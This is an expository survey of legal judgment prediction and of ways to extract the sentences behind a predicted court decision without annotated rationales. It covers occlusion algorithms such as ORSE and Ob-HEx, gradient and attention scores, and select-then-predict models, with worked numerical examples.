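# Explaining predicted court decisions by their sentences, without annotated explanations

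## The task: naming the sentences behind a predicted judgment

Legal judgment prediction is a natural language processing task in which a program reads a court case without its decision and predicts what the court decided. Researchers have built such programs for the European Court of Human Rights and for courts in several countries, including India, China, Switzerland, France, Brazil and the United States. The usual motive is to reduce backlogs, since an early prediction might help judges and clerks review cases or decide which to take first. The first systems were simple. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) describes one from 2016 that used word counts and topics from 584 European Court cases. Neural networks have since become the standard method.

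A prediction alone gives a lawyer nothing to check or contest, so researchers have added a second output, the sentences of the case that support the predicted outcome. *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) defines this task for the Supreme Court of India. The input is the text of a case without the passage that states the decision. The first output is 1 for an accepted appeal and 0 for a rejected one, and the second is a set of sentences from the same text. In practice, the program scores every sentence and the designer decides how many of the highest-scoring ones to keep. Malik and colleagues keep roughly the top 40% of sentences in each passage that favoured the prediction. This is called an extractive explanation because the program selects existing sentences and writes nothing new.

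The task is hard because the program learns only from case texts and their recorded outcomes, called decision labels. It never receives an example of a rationale, meaning the passages that someone offers as the reasons for an outcome. Malik and colleagues justify this restriction by saying that annotated explanations are difficult to obtain, so a model trained to predict should be able to explain without further training. Annotated explanations are indeed hard to obtain, but Malik and colleagues assume that a model can explain whatever it can predict, and much of the later research in effect tests that assumption.

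### Decision labels and rationales

Courts publish their decisions, and a judgment usually states its outcome near the end in fairly predictable wording. Malik and colleagues downloaded Indian Supreme Court cases from 1947 to April 2020, removed the closing passages, and used pattern-matching rules to extract the outcome labels from those passages. This gave them 34,816 cases. A similar collection for Chinese criminal law has almost 2.7 million.

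Someone with legal training has to read each judgment and mark the passages that form its gold rationale, the reference against which a program's choice is compared. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lists eight earlier collections of cases for judgment prediction, only two of which contained any expert-marked explanations, for 50 and 56 cases. Later collections made with similar care have stayed about as small. For *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), a lawyer and two master's students in law marked 108 cases over five months. They read each judgment in full, consulted the legislation and earlier case law where needed, and then met to settle their disagreements.

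Nigam and colleagues did build a large set, PredEx, with marked passages for 15,222 Indian cases. Ten law students worked on it from April 2022 to October 2023, each handling about 30 judgments a week. Even in a 40-hour week, that leaves at most 80 minutes for each judgment, which averages about 4,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The students also had the narrower job of copying out the segments pivotal to the judge's stated reasoning, without adding legal analysis of their own. Normally only one student read each document.

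Published figures for pay are harder to find. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice in Chinese civil cases, reports $7 an hour for undergraduate annotators and $15 for reviewers with master's degrees in law. The job is different, but the rates give some idea of the premium on legal training. The five experts who marked the Indian cases for Malik and colleagues were a law professor and his students, who took part voluntarily. *Vichara* (2026), a recent system for Indian appeals, still uses the 56 cases they marked for testing, alongside 3,044 cases from PredEx.

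Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights provide a cheaper substitute for expert annotation, because they set out the facts in numbered paragraphs and the court cites those numbers in its reasoning. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, automatically collected the cited paragraphs as "silver" rationales for about 11,000 cases. They also had a legal expert mark 50 cases by hand. The silver rationales usually missed paragraphs that the expert had chosen, and they included others that the court had cited only for technical reasons. The other expert-annotated, or "gold", sets for this court are no bigger. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) uses one expert's annotations of 50 cases, and Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, use two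 experts' annotations of the same 40 cases.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use Indian, European or Swiss cases. An extracted sentence does not mean the same thing in all of them, because the text and the label differ.

| Dataset | Cases | Text the model reads | Meaning of the label | Cases with gold rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDC, India (Malik and colleagues) | 34,816 | The judgment, including the court's reasoning, without the closing decision | Appeal accepted or rejected | 56, all from the test set |
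| European Court, allegations (Chalkidis and colleagues) | 11,000 | Paragraphs of fact | Convention articles that the applicant says the state breached | 50 |
| European Court, violations (Xu and colleagues) | 11,000 | Paragraphs of fact, plus the alleged articles | Articles that the court found the state had breached | 40 |
| Swiss-Judgment-Prediction (Niklaus and colleagues) | 85,268 | The facts section | Request approved or dismissed | 108, from Santosh and colleagues |

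In ILDC (the Indian Legal Documents Corpus), the model's input is nearly the whole judgment, including the facts, arguments, statutes, precedents, the lower court's ruling and most of the Supreme Court's own reasoning. This is prediction only in a loose sense, since the judges wrote the text to support a decision they had already reached. Malik and colleagues removed the names of judges and parties after legal experts warned them that a judge's identity can be a strong clue to the outcome. The label is also coarse, because a case that bundles several appeals is labelled "accepted" if the court accepted any of them. The text of such a case may therefore include passages explaining why the court rejected the other appeals.

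The gold rationales in ILDC explain the experts' own predictions, which do not always match the court's decisions. Each expert first predicted the outcome, with an average accuracy of about 94%, and then marked the sentences that explained the prediction. The experts also ranked these sentences, with rank 1 for those leading immediately to the decision and rank 4 or lower for essential background facts.

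The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The model by Chalkidis and colleagues predicts which of 40 articles the applicant invoked, not how the court ruled. They chose this easier task because the facts alone are usually enough for it, whereas the court's ruling depends heavily on precedent. A paragraph that the model extracts for Article 3, the prohibition of torture, therefore supports the claim that somebody complained of ill-treatment, but doesn't show whether the court agreed. Xu and colleagues come closer to predicting the court's decision. Their models take the facts and the alleged articles and predict which breaches the court found, and their experts marked passages separately for each alleged article.

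Swiss-Judgment-Prediction contains decisions of the Federal Supreme Court from 2000 to 2020, in German, French and Italian. Niklaus and colleagues withheld the "considerations", the section with the legal reasoning. Court clerks had told them that this section takes about 85% of the time spent drafting a decision (about half in penal law), so a program that needed it could be used only after most of the work was done. Withholding it makes the test fairer than the Indian one, but still imperfect, because the court drafts the facts together with the reasoning and often words them to support it. Niklaus and colleagues also simplified the labels by counting partial approvals and dismissals as full ones, and they dropped cases that ended on formal grounds. More than three quarters of the remaining cases are dismissals, so a program could reach that accuracy by always answering "dismissed".

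The Swiss experts marked sentences that oppose the outcome as well as those that support it. They could see the entire judgment, while the models they were checking had only the facts.

### How a classifier reads a long judgment

BERT, the text-reading network behind many of these systems, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. The average ILDC case has more than 3,000, and the longest runs to hundreds of thousands. The common solution is a hierarchical classifier, which reads a judgment in pieces and then combines them. Prasad, Boughanem and Dkaki (2023), in *A Hierarchical Neural Framework for Classification and its Explanation*, set out the steps:

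1. The program cuts the judgment into chunks, often of 512 tokens. Each chunk repeats the last hundred or so tokens of the one before, so that a cut does less damage to the sense.
2. The researchers take an encoder, a network that has already learned general patterns of language, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the legal task. It practises predicting the outcome from single chunks. A chunk has no outcome of its own, so it inherits the label of the whole case.
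3. The fine-tuned encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content.
4. A second, smaller network takes in all the vectors of a case together and produces the final probability.

On ILDC, Malik and colleagues got 70% accuracy from an encoder called XLNet when it read only the last 512 tokens of a case. Adding a second network that read the sequence of chunks in both directions raised accuracy to 78%. Prasad and colleagues later reached 84%, using an encoder already trained on Indian legal text and a second network that also received a rough guess at which chunks played similar roles in different judgments.

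The inherited labels in step 2 are crude. A chunk that lists hearing dates or sets out the losing side's argument gets the same label as the chunk in which the court gives its reasons. Some of this noise should average out over thousands of cases. But the training signal does not distinguish a legal reason from a phrase that merely tends to accompany one outcome, and a model can lower its error by learning either.

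Not every hierarchical classifier passes a case's label to its chunks in this way. For their best model, Malik and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on only the final 512 tokens of each case, then applied it to every chunk. They also built a variant from a smaller set of cases with a single outcome, giving every chunk its case's label, and it did slightly worse, at 75%. Chalkidis and colleagues use the court's own paragraphs instead of fixed-length chunks and train both levels together, so only the complete case has a label. In all these methods, anything the model learns about a single sentence comes indirectly, from the outcomes of whole cases.

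Identifying the sentences behind such a model's prediction requires another method. One option, called occlusion, is to remove text and see how the prediction changes. Another is to build the model so that it selects passages before it predicts.

### Explaining the model and explaining the court

"The sentences behind this outcome" can mean the sentences that moved the program's prediction or the sentences that legally justify the decision. Malik and colleagues treat the two as one. They define an explanation as the sentences that best justify the final decision, find those sentences by measuring their effect on the model, and then compare the result with what lawyers marked.

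This would do no harm if the model reasoned like a lawyer. But their best model is wrong in about 22% of test cases, and in those cases the sentences that led to its prediction favour an outcome the court did not reach. A list of those sentences could explain the prediction perfectly and still be useless as a justification of the judgment. Prasad and colleagues are more guarded about their own output. They write that the extracted sentences "cannot exactly serve as the explanation" and offer them to experts as a guide to what led to the prediction.

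Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, who in this field are mostly lawyers.

A Swiss experiment shows how a faithful explanation can differ from a plausible one. Santosh and colleagues replaced the lower court's name in the facts section with another court's. The name averages seven words in a text of about 350, yet in some cases the swap reversed the prediction. A faithful explanation of such a prediction has to include the lower court's name, which no lawyer would accept as a reason to dismiss an appeal. A well-chosen passage about the dispute itself would be far more plausible, but it would misrepresent what the model had done.

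Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Gold rationales cannot establish faithfulness either, because they record what a model *should* have relied on, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead of a pass or fail.

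*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationales in several kinds of text, makes the same separation and proposes two measures of faithfulness that need no expert. Sufficiency is how well the model's confidence in its prediction holds up when it is given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is how much that confidence falls when the rationale is removed from the full text.

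## Scoring sentences by removing them from the input

Occlusion is the most direct way to find the sentences that influenced a prediction. The program hides part of the case text, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. This requires no annotated explanations and no further training. Researchers used occlusion on image classifiers before they applied it to judgments, covering part of a picture to see whether the network still classified the picture correctly.

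Scoring sentences this way is harder with hierarchical classifiers, because the encoder reads only one chunk at a time and the second network receives only chunk vectors. Three algorithms written for the Indian cases in ILDC therefore work in two passes. They first look for the chunks that affect the final prediction, then for the sentences that matter within those chunks.

### The original ILDC algorithm

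Malik and colleagues turned to occlusion after other methods failed. Attention weights and integrated gradients, both explained later, highlighted only a few words or short phrases of a judgment. LIME, which tests many altered copies of a text, was unusable on documents this long.

Their first pass scores the chunks:

1. The full model reads the case and predicts an outcome with probability p.
2. The program blanks out the vector of one chunk and runs the second network again. The same outcome now has probability p′.
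3. The chunk's score is p − p′, so a positive score means that the chunk supported the prediction.
4. The program does this for every chunk and drops those without a positive score.

The second pass uses only the encoder. The program splits each remaining chunk into sentences, hides them one at a time and records the encoder's logit for the outcome that the full model predicted. A logit is the raw number that a network converts into a probability. Each sentence's score is the fall in the logit when that sentence is hidden, divided by the sentence's length. The program then keeps the highest-scoring sentences in each chunk, about 40% of them.

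Dividing the drop in the logit by sentence length keeps long sentences from scoring highest just because hiding them removes more text, but it may overcorrect. A 10-word sentence that lowers the logit by 0.2 scores 0.02, while a 50-word sentence that lowers it by 0.5 scores only 0.01. Using a single logit is also slightly risky because, with two possible outcomes, the probability depends on the gap between two logits, and hiding a sentence can change both.

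More oddly, the chunk score only decides whether a chunk stays in. A chunk that raised the probability by 0.30 and one that raised it by 0.001 each contribute about 40% of their sentences to the explanation. A reader of the extract cannot tell which chunk each sentence came from.

### ORSE

Prasad and colleagues use the chunk score in calculating the sentence scores. Their algorithm, ORSE (Occlusion sensitivity-based Relevant Sentence Extractor), measures changes in loss instead of probability. Loss is the penalty for giving a label too low a probability. With two outcomes it equals −ln(p), where p is the probability of the label, so it is 0.223 at p = 0.80 and 0.693 at p = 0.50. ORSE uses the model's predicted label, not the court's decision, so it can explain a wrong prediction as readily as a right one.

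Every hidden part, whether chunk or sentence, gets the score

S = s × (loss with the part hidden − loss of the whole + δ)

where s is a weight and δ is a constant that keeps the score above zero. In the first pass the program hides chunk vectors one at a time, with s = 1. In the second it goes through the chunks, runs the encoder on each with one sentence hidden at a time, and sets s to the chunk's score from the first pass. "The whole" now means the whole chunk. A sentence that shifts the encoder's output thus counts for more if its chunk mattered more to the final prediction.

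The program ranks all the sentences of the judgment in a single list, keeps the top k% (k is 20, 30 or 40 in the experiments), and puts the kept sentences back in their original order. It excludes no chunk in advance and does not divide scores by sentence length.

In the chunk pass, the published procedure sets the loss of the whole input to 0, on the grounds that a label compared with itself has no loss. This raises every chunk's score by the same amount, so the order of the chunks stays the same but their relative weights change. Suppose the model predicts acceptance with probability 0.80, hiding chunk A lowers this to 0.50, and hiding chunk B changes nothing. Leaving δ aside, subtracting the real loss of 0.223 would give A a weight of 0.470 and B a weight of 0. Subtracting 0 instead gives A 0.693 and B 0.223, so sentences in B carry about a third of the weight of those in A, even though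 hiding B made no difference.

The constant δ doesn't change the ranking of sentences within a chunk, but it can reverse the ranking of sentences from different chunks, because the program multiplies it by s. Suppose a sentence in A raises the encoder's loss by 0.05 and a sentence in B raises it by 0.25. With δ = 0, the sentence in B scores higher (0.056 against 0.035), but with δ = 0.1, the sentence in A does (0.104 against 0.078). A larger δ makes the ranking depend more on the chunk and less on the sentence.

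### Ob-HEx

Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem (2024), in *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents*, present a revised version, Ob-HEx (Occlusion-based Hierarchical Explanation-extractor). It works for any number of levels, with the score at each level serving as the weight for the level below. The main change is that Ob-HEx rescales the scores before using them:

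Ŝ = (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + δ

Here S is the weight times the change in loss, and δ is 0.01, so the scores at each level range from 0.01 to 1.01.

Subtracting the lowest score cancels any constant that all the chunks share, so it no longer matters that the loss of the whole input is missing. In the example above, A now gets 1.01 and B gets 0.01, a ratio of about a hundred to one, compared with three to one under ORSE. But rescaling also stretches trivial differences to the same range as important ones. If hiding each of three chunks gives losses of 0.223, 0.224 and 0.230, none of them affects the prediction much, yet their weights are 0.01, 0.15 and 1.01.

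The chunk weights also have an effect only if the program takes the lowest and highest scores from the whole judgment. If it took them from each chunk separately, s would cancel out of the fraction and the best sentence of every chunk would score 1.01. The equation doesn't show which is meant, but the stated purpose of comparing sentences from different chunks calls for using the whole judgment.

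Ob-HEx keeps only the top 15% or 10% of sentences. Prasad and colleagues found that the original algorithm's extracts were only 8.6% longer than those of Ob-HEx at 15%. The difference must be small partly because the original algorithm takes nothing from the chunks it has dropped. Sentence length probably contributes too, since the original divides scores by length and so favours short sentences, while Ob-HEx favours long ones. Both ORSE and Ob-HEx match the passages that lawyers marked somewhat better than the original does.

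### Counting the model runs

Occlusion is slow because each hidden part requires another run. An average ILDC judgment of about 3,200 tokens makes 8 chunks of 512 tokens, each sharing 100 with the next. If a chunk holds 18 sentences, the count for ORSE or Ob-HEx is as follows:

- 8 runs of the encoder, to produce the chunk vectors
- 9 runs of the second network, one on all the vectors and one for each hidden chunk
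- 144 runs of the encoder, one for each hidden sentence

That makes 161 encoder runs, compared with 9 for the prediction alone. The original algorithm needs fewer because it skips the sentences in the chunks it has dropped. Under the same assumptions, the longest test case in ILDC, at about 55,700 tokens, has roughly 135 chunks and needs more than 2,400 runs.

Prasad and colleagues describe the running time as quadratic in document length. The running time of a transformer, the type of network they use as encoder, does grow quadratically with its input, but no chunk exceeds a fixed length, so the number of encoder runs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences. This much computation is manageable for a single case that a lawyer wants explained, but it would be a burden for a court that wanted an explanation with every prediction.

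### An invented appeal

A small example shows what these scores can and cannot detect. A civil servant appeals against his dismissal, and the model gives a probability of 0.80 that the appeal will be accepted. The case has six sentences and fits into one chunk, so chunk weights can be ignored. Suppose also that the probabilities come from the final prediction.

| Sentence | P(accept) when hidden | Change in loss | Rescaled as in Ob-HEx |
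|---|---|---|---|
| S1. He joined the service in 1998. | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.23 |
| S2. The department dismissed him after an inquiry. | 0.79 | 0.013 | 0.27 |
| S3. It gave him no chance to answer the charges. | 0.77 | 0.038 | 0.35 |
| S4. The High Court upheld the dismissal. | 0.86 | −0.072 | 0.01 |
| S5. The inquiry heard no evidence from him. | 0.76 | 0.051 | 0.39 |
| S6. This Court granted leave to appeal. | 0.62 | 0.255 | 1.01 |

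The loss on the whole text is −ln(0.80) = 0.223. Without S6 it is −ln(0.62) = 0.478, a rise of 0.255. Without S5 it is −ln(0.76) = 0.274, a rise of 0.051. S4 has a negative score because the predicted probability of acceptance rises when the High Court's ruling is removed.

The rescaled scores don't show whether a sentence supports or opposes the prediction. S1 has no influence and still gets 0.23, while S4, which counts against the prediction, gets 0.01. This hardly matters for choosing supporting sentences, but a lawyer might well want to know which sentence counted most strongly for the other side.

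If the program keeps the top 20% of the six sentences, it can select only one, S6. At 40% it can select two, and adds S5. Leave to appeal is permission to bring the case before the court. It gives no legal reason to decide the case in the appellant's favour, so the extract is not plausible, though it may be faithful.

If the program hides S3 and S5 together and the probability of acceptance falls to 0.35, the loss becomes 1.050, a rise of 0.827. That is more than three times the rise for S6 and about nine times the sum of the rises for S3 and S5 hidden separately. The prediction also reverses. The model relied mainly on the unfairness of the inquiry, which both sentences express. When the program hid only one of them, the other still supported the prediction, so each looked nearly irrelevant.

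Court judgments are prone to this error because they can repeat the same point. A complaint about an unfair hearing may appear in the facts, the appellant's arguments, the account of the lower court's ruling and the Supreme Court's own reasoning. The overlap between chunks also duplicates text. With 100 shared tokens in every 512, about a quarter of a long judgment appears in two chunks, and hiding a sentence in one of them leaves it readable in the other.

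The chunk pass gives some protection because it hides many sentences at once. If S3 and S5 belonged to one chunk of a longer judgment, hiding that chunk would cause a large drop, so the chunk would get a large weight. But the sentence pass then distributes this weight according to single removals, so most of it would go to S6.

Hiding sentences in pairs would reveal a reason that is stated twice. But while six sentences make only 15 pairs, the 144 sentences of the average judgment make 10,296, and pairs would miss a reason stated three or four times, which may well happen. Removing one sentence at a time can also give sentences too much credit. When two sentences matter only in combination, hiding either one removes their whole effect, so each gets full credit for it.

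### Text with holes in it

ORSE and Ob-HEx hide part of a judgment by replacing it with zeros, but the model was trained on complete judgments. Its output may therefore change because it has lost information it used, or because the input is unlike its training data. The occlusion score combines both effects, and neither algorithm includes a test to separate them.

An experiment on European Court cases suggests that the problem may be serious. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the court had found a violation. They then hid the passages picked out by various scoring methods and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell, as a share of the fall when they hid the entire text. The share was 0.45 for passages chosen at random, compared with 0.46 for LIME, 0.43 for integrated gradients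 and 0.42 for attention.

These methods may be no better than chance at finding the text the classifier uses, or the classifier may react to missing text regardless of where it is. The figures fit both explanations, and the methods also chose extracts of different lengths, which makes the comparison even less clear. Either way, a drop in confidence after hiding a sentence is weak evidence about that sentence unless someone has also tested hiding other sentences at random.

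A possible remedy is to retrain the classifier on text with gaps, so that gaps are no longer unusual in its input. Namazov and colleagues did this as a separate test. But retraining produces a different classifier, whose accuracy shows what a model can still learn from the remaining text. The original classifier may have relied on something else.

### The encoder's prediction and the final prediction

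The sentence scores of all three algorithms have a further weakness, which the example of the invented appeal left out. The second pass computes them from the encoder's output, but the encoder does not make the final prediction. During fine-tuning, the encoder had a small output layer of its own, which was trained to predict the outcome from a limited stretch of text. The finished model ignores that layer and passes the chunk's vector to the second network. The second pass still scores each sentence by its effect on the discarded layer's output.

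The two may disagree, because the vector may carry information about a sentence that the second network uses and the encoder's output layer does not. Suppose that hiding a chunk sharply weakens the final prediction because of one sentence about the unfair inquiry, while the encoder's output depends mainly on a stock phrase elsewhere in the chunk. The chunk then gets a high weight because of the inquiry sentence, but that weight goes mainly to the stock phrase.

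The mismatch should be greatest in the model of Malik and colleagues, whose encoder was trained to predict decisions only from the last 512 tokens of each case. The second pass also applies the model to chunks of facts from the opening pages, a kind of text its output layer was not trained on.

With little extra computation, the program could instead measure how hiding a sentence changes the predicted decision. It would hide the sentence, encode its chunk again, put the new vector back among the old vectors of the other chunks, and run the second network. For the average judgment, this adds 144 runs of the second network, which is small. The encoder, which takes much more computation, would still run 144 times, plus some repeats for sentences that fall in two chunks.

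Benedetto, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *PoliToHFI at SemEval-2023 Task 6*, avoid the mismatch by encoding each sentence, rather than each chunk, as a vector. A second network combines these vectors into a prediction, so leaving one out directly shows what that sentence contributes to the final output. The encoder runs only once per sentence. However, it reads each sentence in isolation, so a sentence beginning "He was therefore" is encoded without its context.

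Leaving sentences out gave almost the same overlap with lawyers' choices as two gradient-based scores did. We shouldn't conclude much from this, because the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 45% on the 50 test cases. Guessing between two equally common outcomes would score about the same. A classifier this weak has hardly any good basis for its predictions, so it is hard to extract good reasons from it.

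Benedetto and colleagues also tried to improve the extracts by favouring sentences that mention statutes, courts, parties and other legal entities. If e is a sentence's score and n is the share of legal entities in it, the new score is e × (1 + βn), with β set by hand. At β = 3 this changed which sentences were selected in about a quarter of the cases. The adjustment may well make an extract more plausible, in that it looks more like a lawyer's, but it also makes the extract less faithful, because n comes from a separate program and has no connection with how the classifier reached its prediction.

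### Attention, gradients and LIME

Other scoring methods are designed to avoid a separate run for every hidden part. Most score each token, and they differ in what the score measures.

Attention weights take the least computation to obtain, because the network produces them anyway. At each layer, a transformer builds a new vector for every token by mixing in the other tokens' vectors, in proportions set by the attention weights. A large weight shows that the network drew heavily on a token, but not whether the token pushed the prediction towards acceptance or dismissal, or whether a later layer used it. A variant called scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient to account for the weight's effect on the output.

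A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of the input numbers changes very slightly. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for all tokens at once. In a hierarchical classifier, this calculation can run through both networks, so the scores refer to the final prediction. But gradients describe only tiny changes, and once a model is almost certain, a tiny change to any word may barely affect the output, even if that word helped make the model certain.

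Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from an empty input, such as a row of padding tokens, and moving in small steps towards the real text. For each input number x with a starting value b, the score is

(x − b) × average gradient along the way from b to x

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the empty one. This helps when two sentences give the same reason. Let x₃ be 1 if the model reads S3 and 0 if it does not, define x₅ the same way for S5, and suppose that either sentence is enough for acceptance. The formula F = x₃ + x₅ − x₃x₅ behaves this way. F is 1 with both sentences present, and removing either one leaves it at 1, so occlusion scores both at 0. The ordinary gradient for S3 is 1 − x₅, which is also 0 when S5 is present. But along the path from the empty text to the real one, x₅ rises from 0 to 1, and the gradient for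 S3 averages 0.5. Each sentence therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in F.

The drawback is that the intermediate steps use text at half or a tenth of its strength, which is at least as unnatural as text with parts removed. The choice of starting point also affects the result. DeepLift, a related method, skips the intermediate steps and compares the network's internal activity on the real text with its activity on a reference input. Malik and colleagues report that DeepLift did not work on their model.

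LIME makes many copies of the text with random parts missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which parts were present, and uses the coefficients as scores. Because LIME removes parts in random groups, some copies of the invented appeal would lack both S3 and S5, and the formula would give the two sentences some of the credit they deserve. But LIME needs a great many copies to estimate a coefficient for each of the thousands of tokens in a judgment. It needs fewer if the parts are whole sentences. The six sentences of the invented appeal have only 64 combinations, so a program could run the model on all of them.

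### Why this outcome and not another

Unlike the methods so far, which identify what supported a prediction, a contrastive explanation identifies what supported the predicted label (the "fact") over a particular alternative (the "foil").

Contrasting the predicted outcome with a foil adds little when there are only two outcomes, because the foil is always the other one, but it becomes useful with three. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained a model on European Court cases to predict, for each article of the Convention, whether the applicant did not invoke it, invoked it without success, or invoked it and won. Contrasting the last two labels can separate evidence of a breach from evidence that merely explains the complaint.

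The method takes the vector that represents the case, keeps only the part that separates the fact from the foil, and measures how this part changes when it hides some of the text. Hiding one token at a time would have taken too much computation, so Staliūnaitė and her co-workers hid whole paragraphs, replacing each with a run of mask tokens of the same length.

An explanation of why the model predicted "breach" and not "no breach" can only be as good as the model's ability to distinguish the two, and this model can barely do so. It correctly classified 87 of the 842 unsuccessful claims in the test set and classified most of the rest as claims that the applicant had never made. The scores had almost no correlation with the paragraphs that the court cited, and neither did the scores from integrated gradients.

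### From word scores to sentence scores

Occlusion can hide a whole sentence and score it directly, but attention, gradients and token-level LIME score each token. A program using these methods has to combine the token scores before it can rank sentences, and how it combines them can determine the ranking.

The most common method is to add up the word scores. Staliūnaitė and colleagues summed the integrated gradients in each paragraph so that they could compare the results with the paragraphs the court cites. A sum favours long passages. Suppose one sentence has 40 words that each score 0.01, and another has 6 words, one scoring 0.24 and the rest zero. The long sentence has the higher sum (0.40 to 0.24), but the short one has the higher average (0.04 to 0.01). Using only the highest word score also favours the short sentence (0.24 to 0.01), and would still do so if the long one had more words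 scoring 0.01.

None of these rules is the correct one. A sum comes closest to the effect of removing the whole sentence if the words act independently, but they seldom do. For example, the meaning of "The inquiry was not fair" depends on "not" and "fair" together. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, so a sentence with strong evidence for both sides can score near zero, like a sentence that only gives a date of birth.

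### Choosing a scoring method for each case

Since no single score is best for every text, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, let the program choose. Their method, which later work abbreviates as ISR, combines token scores with occlusion:

1. Several methods, including attention, integrated gradients, DeepLift and LIME, each score every token of the text.
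2. From each set of scores the program forms candidate rationales of different lengths. Some consist of the highest-scoring tokens wherever they stand, others of one unbroken stretch.
3. It hides each candidate in turn and measures how far the model's output moves from its output on the full text.
4. It keeps the candidate that moves the output most.

So one text may get a short extract from LIME and another a longer one from attention. The search takes many runs, but trying lengths in steps of 2% of the text instead of one token made it about seven times faster on long inputs.

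Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method on film reviews, news, medical abstracts and reading-comprehension questions. On the reading questions, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.47 with the best fixed settings to 0.69. The gain is less impressive because the program selects rationales by almost the same quantity. Sufficiency is a fairer test because it isn't used in the selection, and the method often lowered it. On the medical abstracts, sufficiency fell from 0.85 to 0.49.

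The same pattern appeared when Namazov and colleagues adapted ISR to European Court cases. They allowed several rationales per case, since a legal outcome rarely rests on one passage, and required each to be an unbroken stretch of at least five tokens. They scored each stretch by adding up its token scores, then merged overlapping stretches and averaged their scores. ISR scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.53 for scaled attention, the best single method with a reported score. For sufficiency, ISR scored 0.28, below the 0.31 of both LIME and scaled attention and barely above the 0.25 of random selection.

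The extracts are hard to read. ISR produced an average of 45 per case, each about 13 tokens long, and they need not begin or end at sentence boundaries. One extract for *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case involving eviction from a flat, is "agreement . 7 . on". Requiring whole sentences would make the extracts readable, but they would then include many words scored as unimportant.

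## Training a model to choose its own supporting passages

All the scoring methods above start with a trained classifier and estimate which text affected its prediction. A select-then-predict model makes the selection part of the prediction. One network, the extractor, reads the whole case and outputs a mask, with a 1 for each passage to keep and a 0 for each to hide. A second network, the predictor, reads only the kept passages and predicts the outcome. If the predictor has no other source of information, the hidden text can affect its output only by influencing what the extractor keeps.

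Both networks learn from the outcome label, without marked rationales. After a wrong prediction, training adjusts the predictor to make better use of the passages it received and the extractor to pass on more useful ones.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design and tested it on beer reviews. Users of a website had rated each beer separately for appearance, smell and palate, and the model had to predict a rating and select the words that supported it. For each review, training tried to lower

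cost = (prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are set by hand. Without the λ₁ term, the extractor could keep the whole review, which is the safest way to predict well. The λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. In about 1,000 reviews with labelled sentences, 96% of the words that the model selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model based on attention weights. For palate, the model's figure was 80%. Lei and colleagues deliberately chose a task with little ambiguity about what counts as a rationale, since it is usually obvious which sentence of a review describes a beer's colour. Identifying the paragraph of a judgment that decides an appeal is much harder.

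*Interpretable Rationale Augmented Charge Prediction System* (Jiang et al., 2018) was an early application of this idea to legal text. It used reinforcement learning to extract short snippets from Chinese criminal cases, which then helped predict the charge.

### Getting a training signal past the mask

Training calculates a gradient, which is how the loss would change if each of the network's internal numbers changed slightly, and then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. A yes-or-no mask prevents this from working for the extractor. Suppose the extractor gives a paragraph a score of 0.43 and keeps only paragraphs that score above 0.5. Raising the score to 0.44 leaves the paragraph hidden, so the predictor's input and the loss stay the same. The gradient is zero, so training doesn't raise the score even if a score above 0.5 would lower the loss. Letting every paragraph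 through at partial strength would restore the gradient, but the predictor would then use every paragraph instead of an extract.

Lei and colleagues get round this by treating the scores as probabilities and drawing masks at random. For each mask they multiply the cost by the gradient of the mask's log-probability, and the average of these products is the gradient they need:

gradient of expected cost = average of [cost × gradient of log p(mask)]

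Suppose the extractor keeps a useful paragraph with probability 0.3, and the loss is 0.2 with the paragraph and 0.9 without it. Let s be the raw score that the network converts into this probability. A mask that keeps the paragraph contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the gradient for s, and a mask that hides it contributes 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is −0.147. Because this is negative, training correctly raises s on average. But three draws in ten give +0.14 and push s the wrong way. Averaging over many draws would remove this noise, but a case with 25 paragraphs has more than 33 million possible masks. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) attributes the method's high variance to the huge number of possible rationales.

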